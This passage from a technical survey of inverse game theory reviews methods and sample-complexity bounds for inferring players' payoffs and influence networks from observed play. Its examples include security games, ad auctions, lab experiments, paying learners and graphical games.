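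The three strategies must differ enough. For every pair of strategies, the protection of each target has to differ by at least some ν. In addition, if we plot the protection of target i against that of target n, the three strategies must form a triangle and not a line. Let κ be twice the area of the smallest such triangle. The number of attacks needed on each strategy is then of the order of

log(n/δ) / (ρ·(ε·ν·κ)²),

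where ρ is again the smallest attack probability and ε the largest error in any target's payoff at any level of protection. (Haghtalab and colleagues write λ for κ, but it has nothing to do with rationality.)

The defender can use these payoff estimates directly to choose a good strategy. If the estimates are accurate to within ε ≤ 1/4 and the defender's own payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the strategy that is best under the estimates gives the defender a payoff at most 8ε below that of the true best strategy. This guarantee doesn't need a condition like the inducibility gap, because a small change in the attacker's payoffs changes a noisy attacker's choice probabilities only slightly, whereas it can make a rational attacker switch targets.

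In simulations with 8 to 16 targets, 2,000 attacks on each of three well-separated strategies were enough to predict attack probabilities to within about 0.02. Haghtalab and colleagues note that rangers in some areas find more than a thousand snares a year. With three randomly drawn strategies, the error fell much more slowly as the number of attacks grew. For eight targets, the product νκ dropped from 0.498 to 0.045, which would multiply the number of attacks the bound requires by about 120.

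The evidence from people is thinner. Haghtalab and colleagues used two existing sets of experiments, with 30 to 50 attacks per game and five defender strategies for each set of payoffs. They fitted the model to the three most different strategies and then to the three most similar ones. Fitting to the most different strategies gave better predictions in 19 of 22 cases in one data set and in 7 of 8 in the other. They tested the predictions on all five strategies, including the three used for fitting, so the results don't purely measure how well the model predicts behavior in new situations. Field data are harder to use because rangers' records show where patrols went on a given day, not the probabilities behind them. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest treating a whole season of patrols as one strategy.

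The result depends heavily on payoffs being linear in protection. Haghtalab and colleagues also handle payoff functions that are only assumed to have no abrupt changes, by approximating them with polynomials. The number of strategies then grows in proportion to 1/ε, but the number of attacks per strategy contains the factor (1/ν)^(24L/ε), where L limits how steeply the payoffs can change. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 240, so no defender could observe enough attacks.

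### When both players are noisy

An outsider who watches two noisy players in a zero-sum game has no control over either side's mix. With λ known, Liao and colleagues estimate the log ratios from the observed frequencies and use least squares to find the feature weights that fit their equations best. If the equilibrium satisfies the rank condition, then after N observed rounds the squared errors over the whole payoff matrix add up to at most the order of

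(m² + n² + (m + n)·log(1/δ)) / N

with probability at least 1 − δ. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many rounds. If both players have n actions, the matrix has n² entries, so the average squared error per entry does not grow with n in this formula.

The formula omits factors that can matter more than the ones it includes. The error in a log ratio depends on how rare the actions are, and with n actions at least one has a probability of 1/n or less. Liao and colleagues include these factors in a related bound, which has both λ² and the square of the rarest action's probability in its denominator. The outsider thus faces the same trade-off as Wu and colleagues' leader, but cannot avoid it by choosing a more informative mix.

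If the rank condition fails, many sets of weights fit the equilibrium equally well, so a single estimate would be arbitrary. Liao and colleagues keep every set of weights, up to a fixed overall size, that comes close enough to solving the estimated equations. As the data accumulate, they reduce the tolerance on the squared error in proportion to 1/N. The Hausdorff distance between this collection and the true set of candidates then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Missing a rare action does less harm here than under exact Nash play. If a logit player seldom takes an action, that action is much worse than the others, and an observer who never sees it is unsure only of how much worse.

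## Players who are still learning: theorems and auction data

An observer who pools a player's moves and treats the frequencies as a strategy assumes that the player has stopped changing. Suppose the player in the running example plays B for the first 310 rounds against a 60/40 opponent, then works out that A is better and never plays B again. After 1,000 rounds, A's share is 69%, and an observer who assumes logit choice with λ = 8 infers a payoff gap of 0.1, which happens to be right. After 10,000 rounds, the share is 96.9% and the inferred gap is 0.43. More data make the estimate worse in this example because it depends on how long the player took to learn and how long the observer watched.

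In a real market the opponents are learning too, so there may be no stable mix of actions to respond to. The no-regret condition, which requires that no fixed action would have done much better in hindsight, can hold even while everyone's behaviour is still changing.

### Values and regrets that fit a bidding history

Nekipelov and colleagues apply this condition to search advertising, where each search triggers an auction for the ad positions on the page. An advertiser pays only when someone clicks, and the price per click is the lowest bid that would have kept the position. The platform knows the rules and everyone's bids but not v, the value of a click to the advertiser, which the researchers assume is constant over the period.

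Because the platform has the bids, it can replay the auctions with one advertiser's bid changed and the others' left alone. Let ΔP(b′) be the extra clicks per period that the advertiser would have won by always bidding b′, and ΔC(b′) the extra cost. The advertiser's average regret is at most ε if

v·ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε for every fixed bid b′.

Suppose an advertiser with no regret averages 10 clicks an hour for a total of $12. A lower fixed bid would have brought 8 clicks for $8, saving $4 and losing 2 clicks, so a click must be worth at least $2 to the advertiser. A higher fixed bid would have brought 12 clicks for $17, adding 2 clicks for $5 more, so a click is worth at most $2.50. Each further alternative bid can narrow this range.

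A more erratic bidder might have the same record, except that the higher fixed bid would have brought the 12 clicks for only $15. Zero regret about that bid requires a value of at most $1.50, but the lower limit is still $2, so no value is consistent with zero regret. If we allow a regret of ε dollars an hour, the value must be at least 2 − ε/2 and at most 1.5 + ε/2. These limits meet at ε = 0.5, where the value is $1.75, and at ε = 1 the value can be anywhere from $1.50 to $2.

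The analyst rarely knows how much regret to allow. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives this as the reason to treat the value and the regret as two unknowns and keep every pair that fits the bids. Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of these pairs the rationalizable set. Each alternative bid contributes one linear inequality, so the set is convex, and its lowest point gives the smallest regret that could explain the history. Because bids come in whole pennies, Nekipelov and colleagues can compute the set by calculating ΔP and ΔC for each possible bid, then taking the largest lower limit and the smallest upper limit on v at each level of regret.

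A busy platform can replay only a sample of its auctions. The boundary of the set depends on a single curve, the extra cost as a function of extra clicks, so estimating the set amounts to estimating that curve. If the curve has no abrupt jumps, the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true sets, after N sampled auctions, is at most of the order of

(log N / N)^(1/3).

Halving the error takes a little more than eight times as many auctions. Smoother curves give faster rates, with an exponent that approaches 1/2. Nekipelov and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one by Athey and Nekipelov (2010), which assumes equilibrium and has an error of order N^(−1/3) under the same conditions. Dropping the equilibrium assumption therefore slows the rate by only a logarithmic factor. It also makes the result less precise in another way, because the regret method estimates a set of values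 instead of the single value that the equilibrium method estimates.

### What the search-advertising data showed

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to nine advertisers on Microsoft's search engine Bing. All were in the same industry. They changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, which suggests that they used bidding software. The data covered one week and every listing (an ad with its own bid) in each account.

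To compare listings of different sizes, they measured regret as a fraction δ of the best payoff that a fixed bid could have earned. For each listing, they inferred the value that made δ smallest. In a typical account, about 30% of the listings had a δ that was practically zero or negative. Regret can be negative because a bidder who changes bids at the right moments can beat every fixed bid. The δs of the other 70% were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 0.4. Bids averaged about 60% of the inferred values. Among listings with positive regret, bids tended to be a slightly smaller fraction of the value when regret was higher.

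Nekipelov and colleagues interpret the low-regret listings as settled and the rest as still learning. Bid patterns give this some support, since one high-regret listing they examined had a rising bid, while a low-regret one had a steadier bid. But a change in the value of a click during the week would also produce regret, because the method fits a single value to all seven days. Nekipelov and colleagues suspect that such changes occurred in the few listings whose bids seemed to exceed the value of a click.

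### The same method where the values are known

Only the nine firms knew what a click was worth to them, but Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, used data from a laboratory auction in which the experimenters had assigned the values. The 120 participants played in groups of five, and each member of a group had a different value between 21 and 45 coins per click. Each group competed in 1,500 auctions, one per second for 25 minutes, and players could change their bids at any time. Half of the groups used the pricing rule of search engines, and the other half used Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) prices, under which bidding one's true value is the best choice whatever the others bid.

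Bids never settled, even under VCG prices, and participants changed them more often as the session went on. Under the search-engine rule, only 13.3% of the auctions had bids that fitted, for some set of participants' values, the equilibrium that one standard method assumes. Nisan and Noti had to adjust the bids in the other auctions before they could use that method.

They used bids from the second half of the session to estimate each participant's value, choosing the value that gave those bids the least regret. Under the search-engine rule, this method's typical (root-mean-square) error was 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two equilibrium methods. Only the difference from the less accurate equilibrium method was statistically significant. Under VCG prices, the regret method and a simple average of the bids both had errors of 23.4%. Assuming low regret instead of equilibrium therefore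 did not make the estimates less accurate, but none of the methods was very accurate.

The errors were largest for participants with low values. In the VCG auctions they were about 40% for the lowest value and 13% for the highest. Participants with the lowest value earned less than half of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while those with the highest fell less than 6% short of it. Values were assigned at random, so differences in ability cannot explain this pattern. Nisan and Noti suggest that participants with low values kept trying to win good positions that were not worth the price to them.

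This makes the high-regret listings on Bing harder to interpret. A high-regret advertiser may be a beginner, but in the laboratory, people who kept overbidding after the initial learning phase also had high regret. Overbidding also distorts the inferred value. Under the search-engine rule, the regret method estimated the lowest value at 137% of its true level on average. An analyst who didn't know the true values would have inferred a higher value and less regret, because the smallest regret that fits a history can never exceed the regret at the true value.

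Field data can therefore show that no constant value makes a bidder's regret small, or that no set of values makes the observed bids an equilibrium. Researchers can also use them to test how well a model forecasts later bids, but not to detect a bias that makes people bid as if their value were different. Agreement between methods is not much reassurance either. The average values from the Bing study were roughly in line with those from equilibrium methods, but in the laboratory's search-engine auctions all three methods overestimated the three lowest values.

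Part of the error came from using only the value with the least regret. Many other values may have almost as little regret, so Nisan and Noti also tried averaging all possible values, giving less weight to those with more regret, and this improved the estimates significantly. Their *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) developed the idea, which resembles quantal response applied to the regret of a whole history instead of the payoff of one choice. On the auction data and a set of two-player experiments, the method was significantly more precise than both the equilibrium methods and the least-regret estimate.

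*Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019) extends the approach from advertisers, who each have one unknown value, to players who may have a separate unknown payoff for each action. It evaluates an estimate by how much regret the player would have if the estimate were true, not by how far the estimate is from the true payoffs.

### Recovering the learning rule

The regret method does not show how a player learns. Experimental economists have often tried to find out by fitting several learning rules to subjects' choices and keeping the one that fits best. In *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning* (2001), Timothy Salmon tested this practice on simulated players whose rules he had chosen. The standard estimates often failed to identify the rule that generated the data.

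In the running example, suppose one player tracks how often the opponent plays Left, while another tracks the average payoff from each of their own actions. Both give logit responses with λ = 8. In the first round, each plays B and the opponent plays Left. The player who tracks the opponent now expects a payoff of 1 from A, but the player who tracks payoffs knows only that B gave 0.3. Over time, both come to value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, and so choose A 69% of the time. Only the early rounds distinguish the rules, so a longer record against the same opponent adds hardly any information about which rule a player uses.

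*Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) suggests another source of evidence: the shape of a bidder's rationalizable set might help estimate the parameters of the bidder's learning algorithm, because it generally depends on them. Salmon's results are a reason to test this first on bidders whose algorithms are known.

### Coordinated drivers and adapting drivers

Players who learn together can end up coordinating their moves, as drivers do when one habitually gives way. Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, compared ways of inferring the payoffs of two drivers who each choose to go or wait. One estimator finds the payoffs and the correlated equilibrium that make the observed pairs of moves most likely. Another assumes that each driver gives a logit response to the other's last move, and fits the resulting long-run frequencies. An older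 method requires only that the observed frequencies come close to satisfying the conditions for a correlated equilibrium. The table gives the average error in the estimated payoff weights after 2,000 observations.

| Data | Correlated equilibrium | Logit response | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract go-or-wait game | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.126 |
| Traffic game with speeds and distances | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.111 |

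In both tests the data came from a correlated equilibrium, so the most accurate estimator was also the one whose model matched the data. In a third test, the drivers followed private signals, and the correlated-equilibrium estimator predicted 86.4% of actions correctly, against 41.8% for the older method. In the fourth, simulated drivers acted without signals, and the logit estimator predicted 72.6% of their actions, whether λ was fixed at 1 or estimated. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues report no accuracy for the other two methods in this test, saying only that the methods' assumptions no longer hold. The study therefore does not measure how much better the logit estimator is when drivers merely adapt to each other.

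The logit estimator also has an identification problem in the abstract game. When both drivers revise at the same moment, their moves are statistically independent in the long run, so separate observations show only how often each driver goes. The estimator has to fit six unknowns to those two frequencies, two payoff weights and a λ for each driver, and many combinations fit equally well. This may be why its error rose from 0.155 with 500 observations to 0.433 with 1,000, before falling again. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues attribute the jump to the high λ fitted at that sample size, which made the estimates more sensitive to sampling noise. Watching the same drivers move repeatedly would provide more information, because it would show how each responds to the other's last move.

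### Paying players to reveal their payoffs

Once a no-regret player has settled on A, a passive observer cannot learn how much better A is than B. Someone who can pay the player could offer a bonus for B and raise it until the player switches, which would reveal the gap in the units of the bonus.

However, a learning player may respond to the bonus very late. Suppose A pays 0.6 and B pays 0.5 for 1,000 rounds, and then a bonus of 0.2 raises B to 0.7. A player who sticks with A for another 1,000 rounds earns 1,200, the same as they would have earned by always choosing B. The player therefore has no regret, even though B was the better action for half of the game. An observer who inferred from the lack of response that the gap between A and B without the bonus exceeds 0.2 would be wrong, because it is only 0.1.

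Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, avoid this problem by adjusting the payments after every round. The principal, the party who pays, starts by offering 1 for each of the player's m actions. Each adjustment lowers the payment for the action just played and raises the others, keeping each payment between 0 and 2 and their sum at m. If the player uses a mixed strategy, the principal first lowers each payment in proportion to that action's probability, then adjusts the payments to restore the sum. The principal estimates each action's payoff as the negative of its average payment over all rounds.

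This works because the principal is in effect playing a zero-sum game in which it tries to minimise the player's total reward. If one action gives a higher total reward than the rest, bonus included, the player can gain by choosing it. The principal therefore does best when its payments cancel the payoff differences between actions. In the example, the average payments approach 0.95 for A and 1.05 for B, and the difference of 0.1 is the payoff gap. The adjustment rule is itself a no-regret algorithm, and when both sides of a zero-sum game have low regret, their average play is close to equilibrium. The principal only needs to know a bound on the player's regret, not the player's payoffs or algorithm.

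If that bound is C√T after T rounds, the principal learns all payoff differences to within ε in a number of rounds of the order of

(m³ + C²m²) / ε².

With several players, the principal studies one at a time. It sends each of the others a private signal naming an action and pays them 2 for playing it, which outweighs any payoff between 0 and 1. The player under study gets a separate signal. The theorem assumes that every player has low regret within each set of rounds that share a signal. This assumption rules out players who build up a surplus in one part of the experiment and then ignore incentives in another. The number of rounds is proportional to 1/ε² and polynomial in M, the number of joint outcomes.

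No method can avoid the factor 1/ε². A player whose payoffs differ from the true ones by less than C/(2√T) per outcome could behave identically and still satisfy the regret bound, so the principal needs at least C²/(4ε²) rounds. For C = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 2,500 rounds. Another lower bound follows because a full description of a game with n players takes on the order of n·M·log(1/ε) bits, and each round reveals at most log M bits. In the worst case, the smallest possible total payment also grows in proportion to the number of rounds needed.

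Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with work on leaders who can change their own strategy but cannot pay the follower. Such a leader cannot in general learn a no-regret follower's payoffs without regularity conditions or knowledge of the follower's algorithm. Payments make this learning possible because they directly change the difference in payoff between any two actions by a known amount. The method requires a principal who sees what each player does and players who value the payment as an addition to their other payoffs.

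### Tests with a fresh start, and private information

Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, reuse the idea of raising and lowering a bonus. They give every test a new signal, or context, and assume that players start learning afresh in each context, so payments from earlier tests don't affect later ones.

When a bonus almost equals the gap, the player is nearly indifferent, and low regret puts little restriction on their choices. Yorulmaz and Başar therefore test two bonuses at each step, one quarter and three quarters of the way along the interval that contains the gap. At most one can be too close to the gap to give a clear result. In the running example with C = 1, the interval starts as 0 to 1, and each bonus for B stays in place for 256 rounds, during which the player's regret can be at most 16. A bonus of 0.75 makes B better than A by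 0.65, so the player can choose A in at most 24 rounds. A bonus of 0.25 makes B better by only 0.15, so the player can choose A in up to 106 rounds, which could be inconclusive. The clear result from the 0.75 bonus lowers the interval's upper limit from 1 to 0.83.

Later tests take longer because the interval is shorter, so the last few account for most of the total. That total is on the order of mC²/ε² for one player, which improves on the earlier dependence on m. For n players, it is on the order of M·n³·C²/ε².

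Yorulmaz and Başar also allow private information, as in poker, where players move in turn and see only their own cards. The principal sees the path that play took but not what the players would have done elsewhere. But regret compares a player's actual strategy with alternatives that might lead to unseen parts of the game, where opponents could behave unexpectedly. The principal therefore pays the opponents to follow a prescribed plan and promises the player under study a larger payment if an opponent departs from it, so that an unseen departure cannot make an alternative strategy look worse.

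In these games the principal learns how much better one action is than another at a given decision point, averaged over the hidden cards and assuming that everyone follows the plan elsewhere. It does not learn the payoff at every possible ending, but these differences are enough to check whether players would want to follow a proposed set of recommendations. If play reaches the decision point with probability ρ, the upper bound on the number of rounds grows as 1/ρ², while the known lower bound grows only as 1/ρ. For a situation that arises once in 100 games, these factors are 10,000 and 100. The principal must also repeat the tests for every combination of complete plans, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of decision points.

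### Learning to cooperate by watching

A newcomer who wants to cooperate with a group may not need to know its members' payoffs exactly. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2025), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, study a newcomer who watches pairs of members play a repeated game and then plays with one of them. Each player's payoffs depend on a private type. The newcomer can see the players' types in the records of earlier games, but not the type of a new partner. The newcomer aims for the partner to do nearly as well as in the partner's worst Pareto-optimal equilibrium (an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players).

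Loftin and colleagues consider two assumptions about a group whose recorded play a newcomer learns from. Members are consistent if they have low regret against anyone, and compatible if any two of them do about as well together as in some Pareto-optimal equilibrium. If members are only consistent, even unlimited records may not help the newcomer, because no-regret players can settle into poor outcomes and the newcomer may never see a good one.

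If members are only compatible, the newcomer has to imitate them. Members may begin with a secret handshake, a sequence of k moves by which each player recognises the other's type, and then spend the rest of the game punishing anyone who gets it wrong. With N actions per player there are N^(2k) possible openings, and the newcomer needs on the order of that many records to be reasonably sure of passing. A later mistake could also trigger the punishment, so in the worst case the newcomer has to copy a member's behaviour for the whole game.

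When members are both consistent and compatible, the newcomer can stop imitating early. It copies a member for the first s rounds, long enough for the pair to reach a good outcome, and then commits to a strategy based on the play so far. A partner with low regret will respond well to that commitment, whatever the group's conventions are. After K recorded games, the imitation error is at most of the order of

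N^(2(s+1))·H·s²·log K / K,

where H is the number of types. The exponent contains s and not the length of the whole game. With two actions, the first factor is 4,096 for s = 5, but about 6 × 10⁶⁰ for a newcomer who has to imitate all 100 rounds of a game. Even the shorter imitation is demanding. With two types, taking the formula at face value, the newcomer would need about 36 million recorded games to bring the error down to 0.1.

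## Recovering networks of influence from equilibrium snapshots and from sequences of moves

In a legislature or a market for phones, hundreds of people may influence one another, and an observer may want to know who influences whom. Kuleshov and Schrijvers proved that finding these links can be intractable in the worst case. Researchers have made progress by restricting how payoffs depend on other players, by aiming to recover the equilibria instead of the links, or by observing players change their choices one at a time.

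### Games on a network

In a graphical game, each player is a node in a graph, and a player's payoff depends only on their own action and on the actions of the players whose arrows point to them. A linear influence game is a simple graphical game in which everyone chooses −1 or +1, such as voting no or yes. Player i earns

x(i)·(Σ w(i,j)·x(j) − b(i)),

where x(i) is player i's action, the weight w(i,j) measures how strongly player j influences player i, and b(i) is a threshold. The best response is +1 if the weighted sum of the others' actions is above the threshold and −1 if it is below. A positive weight makes player i want to copy player j, and a negative one makes player i want to do the opposite.

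Suppose there are three players, with all weights equal to 1 and all thresholds equal to 0. If players 2 and 3 choose +1, player 1 earns 2 by choosing +1 and −2 by choosing −1. Any player who disagrees with the other two would therefore rather switch. So the game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises, one where everyone chooses +1 and one where everyone chooses −1.

### Equilibria mixed with noise

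Honorio and Ortiz (2012), in *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data*, consider an observer who sees only final outcomes, such as senators' recorded votes without the bargaining that preceded them. Each snapshot is a joint action, meaning one action for every player. With probability q it is an equilibrium of the game, and otherwise it is some other joint action. With n players and r equilibria, the probability of a joint action is

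q/r if it is an equilibrium, and (1 − q)/(2ⁿ − r) if it is not.

At q = 0.8, the two equilibria in the three-player game each have a probability of 40%, and the six other joint actions each have 3.3%. At q = 0.2, each equilibrium would have a probability of 10%, lower than the 13.3% for each of the other joint actions. Honorio and Ortiz therefore require q to exceed r/2ⁿ, the share of all joint actions that are equilibria, which is 1/4 here. They prove that unlimited snapshots then reveal both the set of equilibria and q.

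Maximum likelihood avoids the all-zero game, which again fits any data. If a candidate game's equilibria account for a share s of the snapshots and a share π of all joint actions, its average log-likelihood, with the best choice of q, is

s·log(s/π) + (1 − s)·log((1 − s)/(1 − π)) − n·log 2.

The last term is the same for every game, so it is omitted from the scores below. The best candidate has few equilibria that together account for many snapshots. The all-zero game scores 0. When q is 0.8 and the sample is large, the true three-player game scores about 0.67, a game with only one of its two equilibria scores 0.24, and a game with both of them and two spurious ones scores 0.30.

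This is called global noise because an error replaces the whole joint action. With 100 players and few equilibria, a noisy snapshot typically has about half of the players not best responding, and it almost never occurs twice, so any joint action that appears twice is almost certainly an equilibrium. Individual noise, which is closer to a tremble, starts from an equilibrium and flips each player's action independently with some probability below one half. If each of 100 players' actions flips with probability 1%, 37% of snapshots have no flips and another 37% have exactly one. Honorio and Ortiz accept that individual noise is more realistic but chose global noise because it is easier to analyse.

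*Learning Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (Ghoshal and Honorio, 2017) allows both kinds of noise, provided that every equilibrium is more likely than every other joint action. Individual noise can violate this condition. Suppose ten neighbours each want to report a fault only if nobody else does. In each of the ten equilibria, a different neighbour reports it. If everyone slips independently with the same probability, the outcome in which nobody reports is one slip away from all ten equilibria. Once that probability is above 10%, this outcome is more common than any single equilibrium, and an observer who looked for the most frequent outcomes would mistake it for an equilibrium.

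### Different networks with the same equilibria

Even an observer who knows the equilibria exactly may not know the network. Honorio and Ortiz give three sets of weights for three players that all have the same two equilibria. The table lists them as a chain, a star and a triangle, and adds a ring with the same equilibria. Its last column shows what would happen if everyone were choosing −1 and an outsider paid player 2 to switch permanently to +1.

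| Network | Who responds to whom | Who follows player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 copies 1, and 3 copies 2 | Player 3 |
| Star | 2 and 3 both copy 1 | Nobody |
| Triangle | Each responds equally to the other two | Nobody has to, since each sees one +1 and one −1 |
| Ring | 2 copies 1, 3 copies 2, and 1 copies 3 | Player 3, then player 1 |

Under either noise model, the probability of a snapshot depends on the network only through its equilibria. These four networks therefore produce identical data, and the observer can recover only the class of games that share a set of equilibria. Honorio and Ortiz select the game in this class with the fewest links, mainly because it is easier to interpret.

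They consider the equilibria sufficient for their purpose, finding the most influential players. Irfan and Ortiz, who introduced linear influence games, define these players as a small group whose choices leave only one equilibrium open to everyone else. A player can fit this definition without influencing anyone in the everyday sense. In the chain, player 3's action identifies the equilibrium just as well as player 1's does, but player 3 affects nobody's payoff.

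Honorio and Ortiz also fitted a linear influence game to US senators' votes in the 110th Congress (2007 to 2009). In the fitted network, senators were more likely to respond to members of their own party, and Republicans had closer links with one another than Democrats did. Obama, Clinton, McCain and Biden had few outgoing links, perhaps because they were busy running for president. These patterns are plausible, but other networks with the same equilibria would fit the votes equally well. Honorio and Ortiz warn that their graph does not identify the true direct influences and checking individual links would require controlled experiments.

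### How many snapshots it takes

Honorio (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning Graphical Games*, analyses maximum likelihood for a broader class of games. Players can have more than two actions, and each player's payoff is a sum of one term for their own action and one for each neighbour who influences them. The proof counts the different sets of equilibria that such games can have, since the number of snapshots needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If at most k players influence each player and k stays fixed as n grows, a sufficient number of snapshots is of the order of

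k·n·log² n / ε².

For dense networks, n²·log n replaces k·n·log² n in the bound. The tolerance ε must be below q/(2r), so the bound grows at least as fast as the square of the number of equilibria.

With this many snapshots, the estimated set contains all the true equilibria but may also contain others. To rule out the others, Honorio needs on the order of k·n³·log² n snapshots for sparse networks and n⁴·log n for dense ones. For a sparse network with 100 players and k = 3, ignoring ε and the unspecified constants, the requirement rises from about 6,400 snapshots to about 64 million. Finding the maximum-likelihood game is also NP-hard.

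Ghoshal and Honorio (2016), in *From Behavior to Sparse Graphical Games*, study a method that runs in polynomial time. It treats each player separately and finds the weights and threshold that minimise the average of

log(1 + exp(−payoff)),

plus a penalty on the total size of the weights, which favours sparse networks. The payoff here is what the candidate weights would give the player for the observed action. This is logistic regression, and it has the same form as the logit choice formula, but here it is only a computational shortcut. The snapshots still come from the global noise model.

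The method requires every player to strictly prefer their equilibrium action in every equilibrium, because otherwise an arbitrarily small error in the weights could eliminate an equilibrium. The chain and the star fail this requirement because player 1 is indifferent, but the ring meets it and produces the same data. Ghoshal and Honorio find that on the order of k⁴·log n snapshots are enough to recover the exact set of equilibria when q is constant, and k²·log n when q is at most about 1/k. For 100 players and k = 3, that is about 370 and 41 snapshots, again without constants. In their 2017 paper, they prove that any method needs at least on the order of k·log n.

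Honorio's lower limit is higher, on the order of k·n·log² n for sparse networks. The noise level better explains the difference than the strict-preference condition to which Ghoshal and Honorio attribute it. Honorio's proof uses games with a single equilibrium and sets q so low that this equilibrium is only about twice as likely as any other joint action. The strict-preference condition does make games easier to learn, but the players in Honorio's proof also strictly prefer their equilibrium actions.

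Ghoshal and Honorio also state a rate of k·log(kn) for this extreme noise level, which cannot be right. With 20 players and two actions each, the equilibrium would appear about once in 524,000 snapshots, whereas k·log(kn) is about 12 for k = 3. No reasonable constant factor closes this gap, which nearly doubles with each additional player.

Their simulations used less extreme noise, with 10 to 20 players and q = 0.01. The number of snapshots needed for reliable recovery grew in line with k²·log n, but the constants were large. The simulations scaled the number of snapshots up or down from a base of roughly 100,000 to 300,000, far more votes than any legislature would hold.

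### When the data are too close to equilibrium

The regression method does worse when there is very little noise. One of the conditions in Ghoshal and Honorio's 2017 theorem is that the number of snapshots must be at least

4k·log(3kn/δ) / (1 − q)

under global noise. With 20 players, k = 3 and a 5% chance of failure, this is about 980 snapshots at q = 0.9 and 98,000 at q = 0.999. As the noise disappears, the requirement goes to infinity.

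The reason is that the actions of players who are always in equilibrium are too closely correlated. Suppose four players always make the same choice. Each of the other three players' actions then predicts player 1's equally well, so the regression could link player 1 to any of them. It might link 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. That game fits every snapshot, but it has two spurious equilibria in which the pairs disagree. With global noise, the players' actions would no longer match perfectly, and the regression would give all three neighbours equal weight, which would eliminate the spurious equilibria.

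This weakness comes more from the method than from the data. An observer who listed the recurring joint actions would find the two true equilibria within a few snapshots. If there were many equilibria, listing them would be impractical, and the observer would need a method that uses the structure of the game.

### Watching players revise

The equilibrium snapshots could not distinguish the four networks because their noise ignored payoffs. Mistakes that depend on payoffs carry more information, as they did when an observer inferred payoff gaps from logit choices. Suppose that players follow logit dynamics, the noisy myopic play in which one player revises at a time. If everyone's threshold is zero, player i chooses +1 with probability

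1 / (1 + exp(−2·Σ θ(i,j)·x(j))),

where θ(i,j) is the rationality parameter λ times the weight of the link. When links are mutual and equally strong in both directions, physicists call this process Glauber dynamics. They use it to describe how the spins in a magnet flip under the influence of their neighbours, and they call its stationary distribution the Ising model. Bresler, Gamarnik and Shah (2014), in *Learning graphical models from the Glauber dynamics*, note that it is equivalent to a model of noisy coordination games.

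In a line, player 2 has a mutual link with each of the others, but players 1 and 3 are not linked. The line and the triangle both have the same two equilibria as before. The table gives the probability that player 1 chooses +1 when revising, if player 2 is choosing +1 and θ is 0.5 for every link.

| Network | Player 3 chooses +1 | Player 3 chooses −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 73% | 73% |
| Triangle | 88% | 50% |

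In the triangle, a change by player 3 shifts player 1's choice probability and so exposes the link. If p and p′ are player 1's probabilities of choosing +1 before and after player 3 switches to −1, then

exp(4θ) = p·(1 − p′) / (p′·(1 − p)),

where θ is the strength of the link between them. In the triangle, the right-hand side is about 7.4 and θ is 0.5. In the line, it is 1 and θ is 0.

Snapshots from the stationary distribution would also distinguish these networks. In the line, player 2 is the lone dissenter 7% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, because the middle player loses more by dissenting. In the triangle, each player is the lone dissenter about 10% of the time. But when links are strong, play may settle too slowly for real data to resemble independent draws from this distribution. A method that uses sequences of moves avoids this problem and can start from any state.

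To test for a link between players 1 and 3, an observer would ideally watch player 1 revise, then player 3 switch, and then player 1 revise again, with nobody else revising in between. With p players, waiting for this sequence takes time of the order of p². Bresler and colleagues only need player 1's other neighbours not to revise in between. The identities of these neighbours are unknown, but there are at most d of them, so they rarely revise within a short enough window. The algorithm divides the record into short windows and looks for ones in which player 1 revises in the first third, player 3 switches in the second and player 1 revises again in the last. It then averages how far player 1's action moves with player 3's across these windows, and draws a link if the average is far enough from zero in either direction.

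If d stays fixed as the network grows, Bresler and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of log p updates per player and p²·log p computing time. Going from a thousand players to a million therefore only doubles the updates needed per player.

### Too much noise and too little

Let α be the strength of the weakest link and β that of the strongest. The number of updates per player that Bresler and colleagues prove sufficient is

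10⁶ · exp(20dβ) · log p / α².

They also prove that no method can succeed in every network with fewer than

exp(2dβ/3) · log p / (32·e⁶·α).

Both strengths include λ. When players are very noisy, α is small and a neighbour's switch hardly changes anyone's behaviour. When they are very precise, dβ is large and they almost always choose what their neighbours favour. With θ = 0.5, for example, a player whose ten neighbours all choose +1 chooses −1 about once in 22,000 updates. After one neighbour switches to −1, that rises to about once in 3,000, but the observer still has to wait thousands of updates to notice. Learning the network is therefore easiest at intermediate noise levels, as it was for learning payoffs.

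These bounds describe how the difficulty grows, but they are not useful for deciding how much data to collect. For 1,000 players with three neighbours each and θ = 0.5, they put the sufficient number of updates per player at about 3 × 10²⁰ and the necessary number at less than one.

### Influence that works through combinations

So far each neighbour's influence has been separate. A player may instead respond to a combination, such as buying a phone only if two friends have the same model. In an extreme case, player 1's payoff is x(1)·x(2)·x(3), so player 1 wants to copy player 2 when player 3 chooses +1 and do the opposite when player 3 chooses −1. If players 2 and 3 choose each action equally often and independently, neither one's action alone helps predict player 1's.

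An observer with independent snapshots would have to search through combinations of players. This task includes a well-known problem called sparse parity with noise, in which k unknown players out of n jointly determine an outcome. Solving it requires relatively few snapshots, on the order of k·log(n/k), but a lot of computing time. Gaitonde, Moitra and Mossel (*Bypassing the Noisy Parity Barrier*, 2024) report that the best known algorithms take time n^(ck), with c between 1/2 and 1. For a group of six among 1,000 players, that is between 10⁹ and 10¹⁸ steps. Researchers widely believed that this growth was unavoidable, though nobody had proved it.

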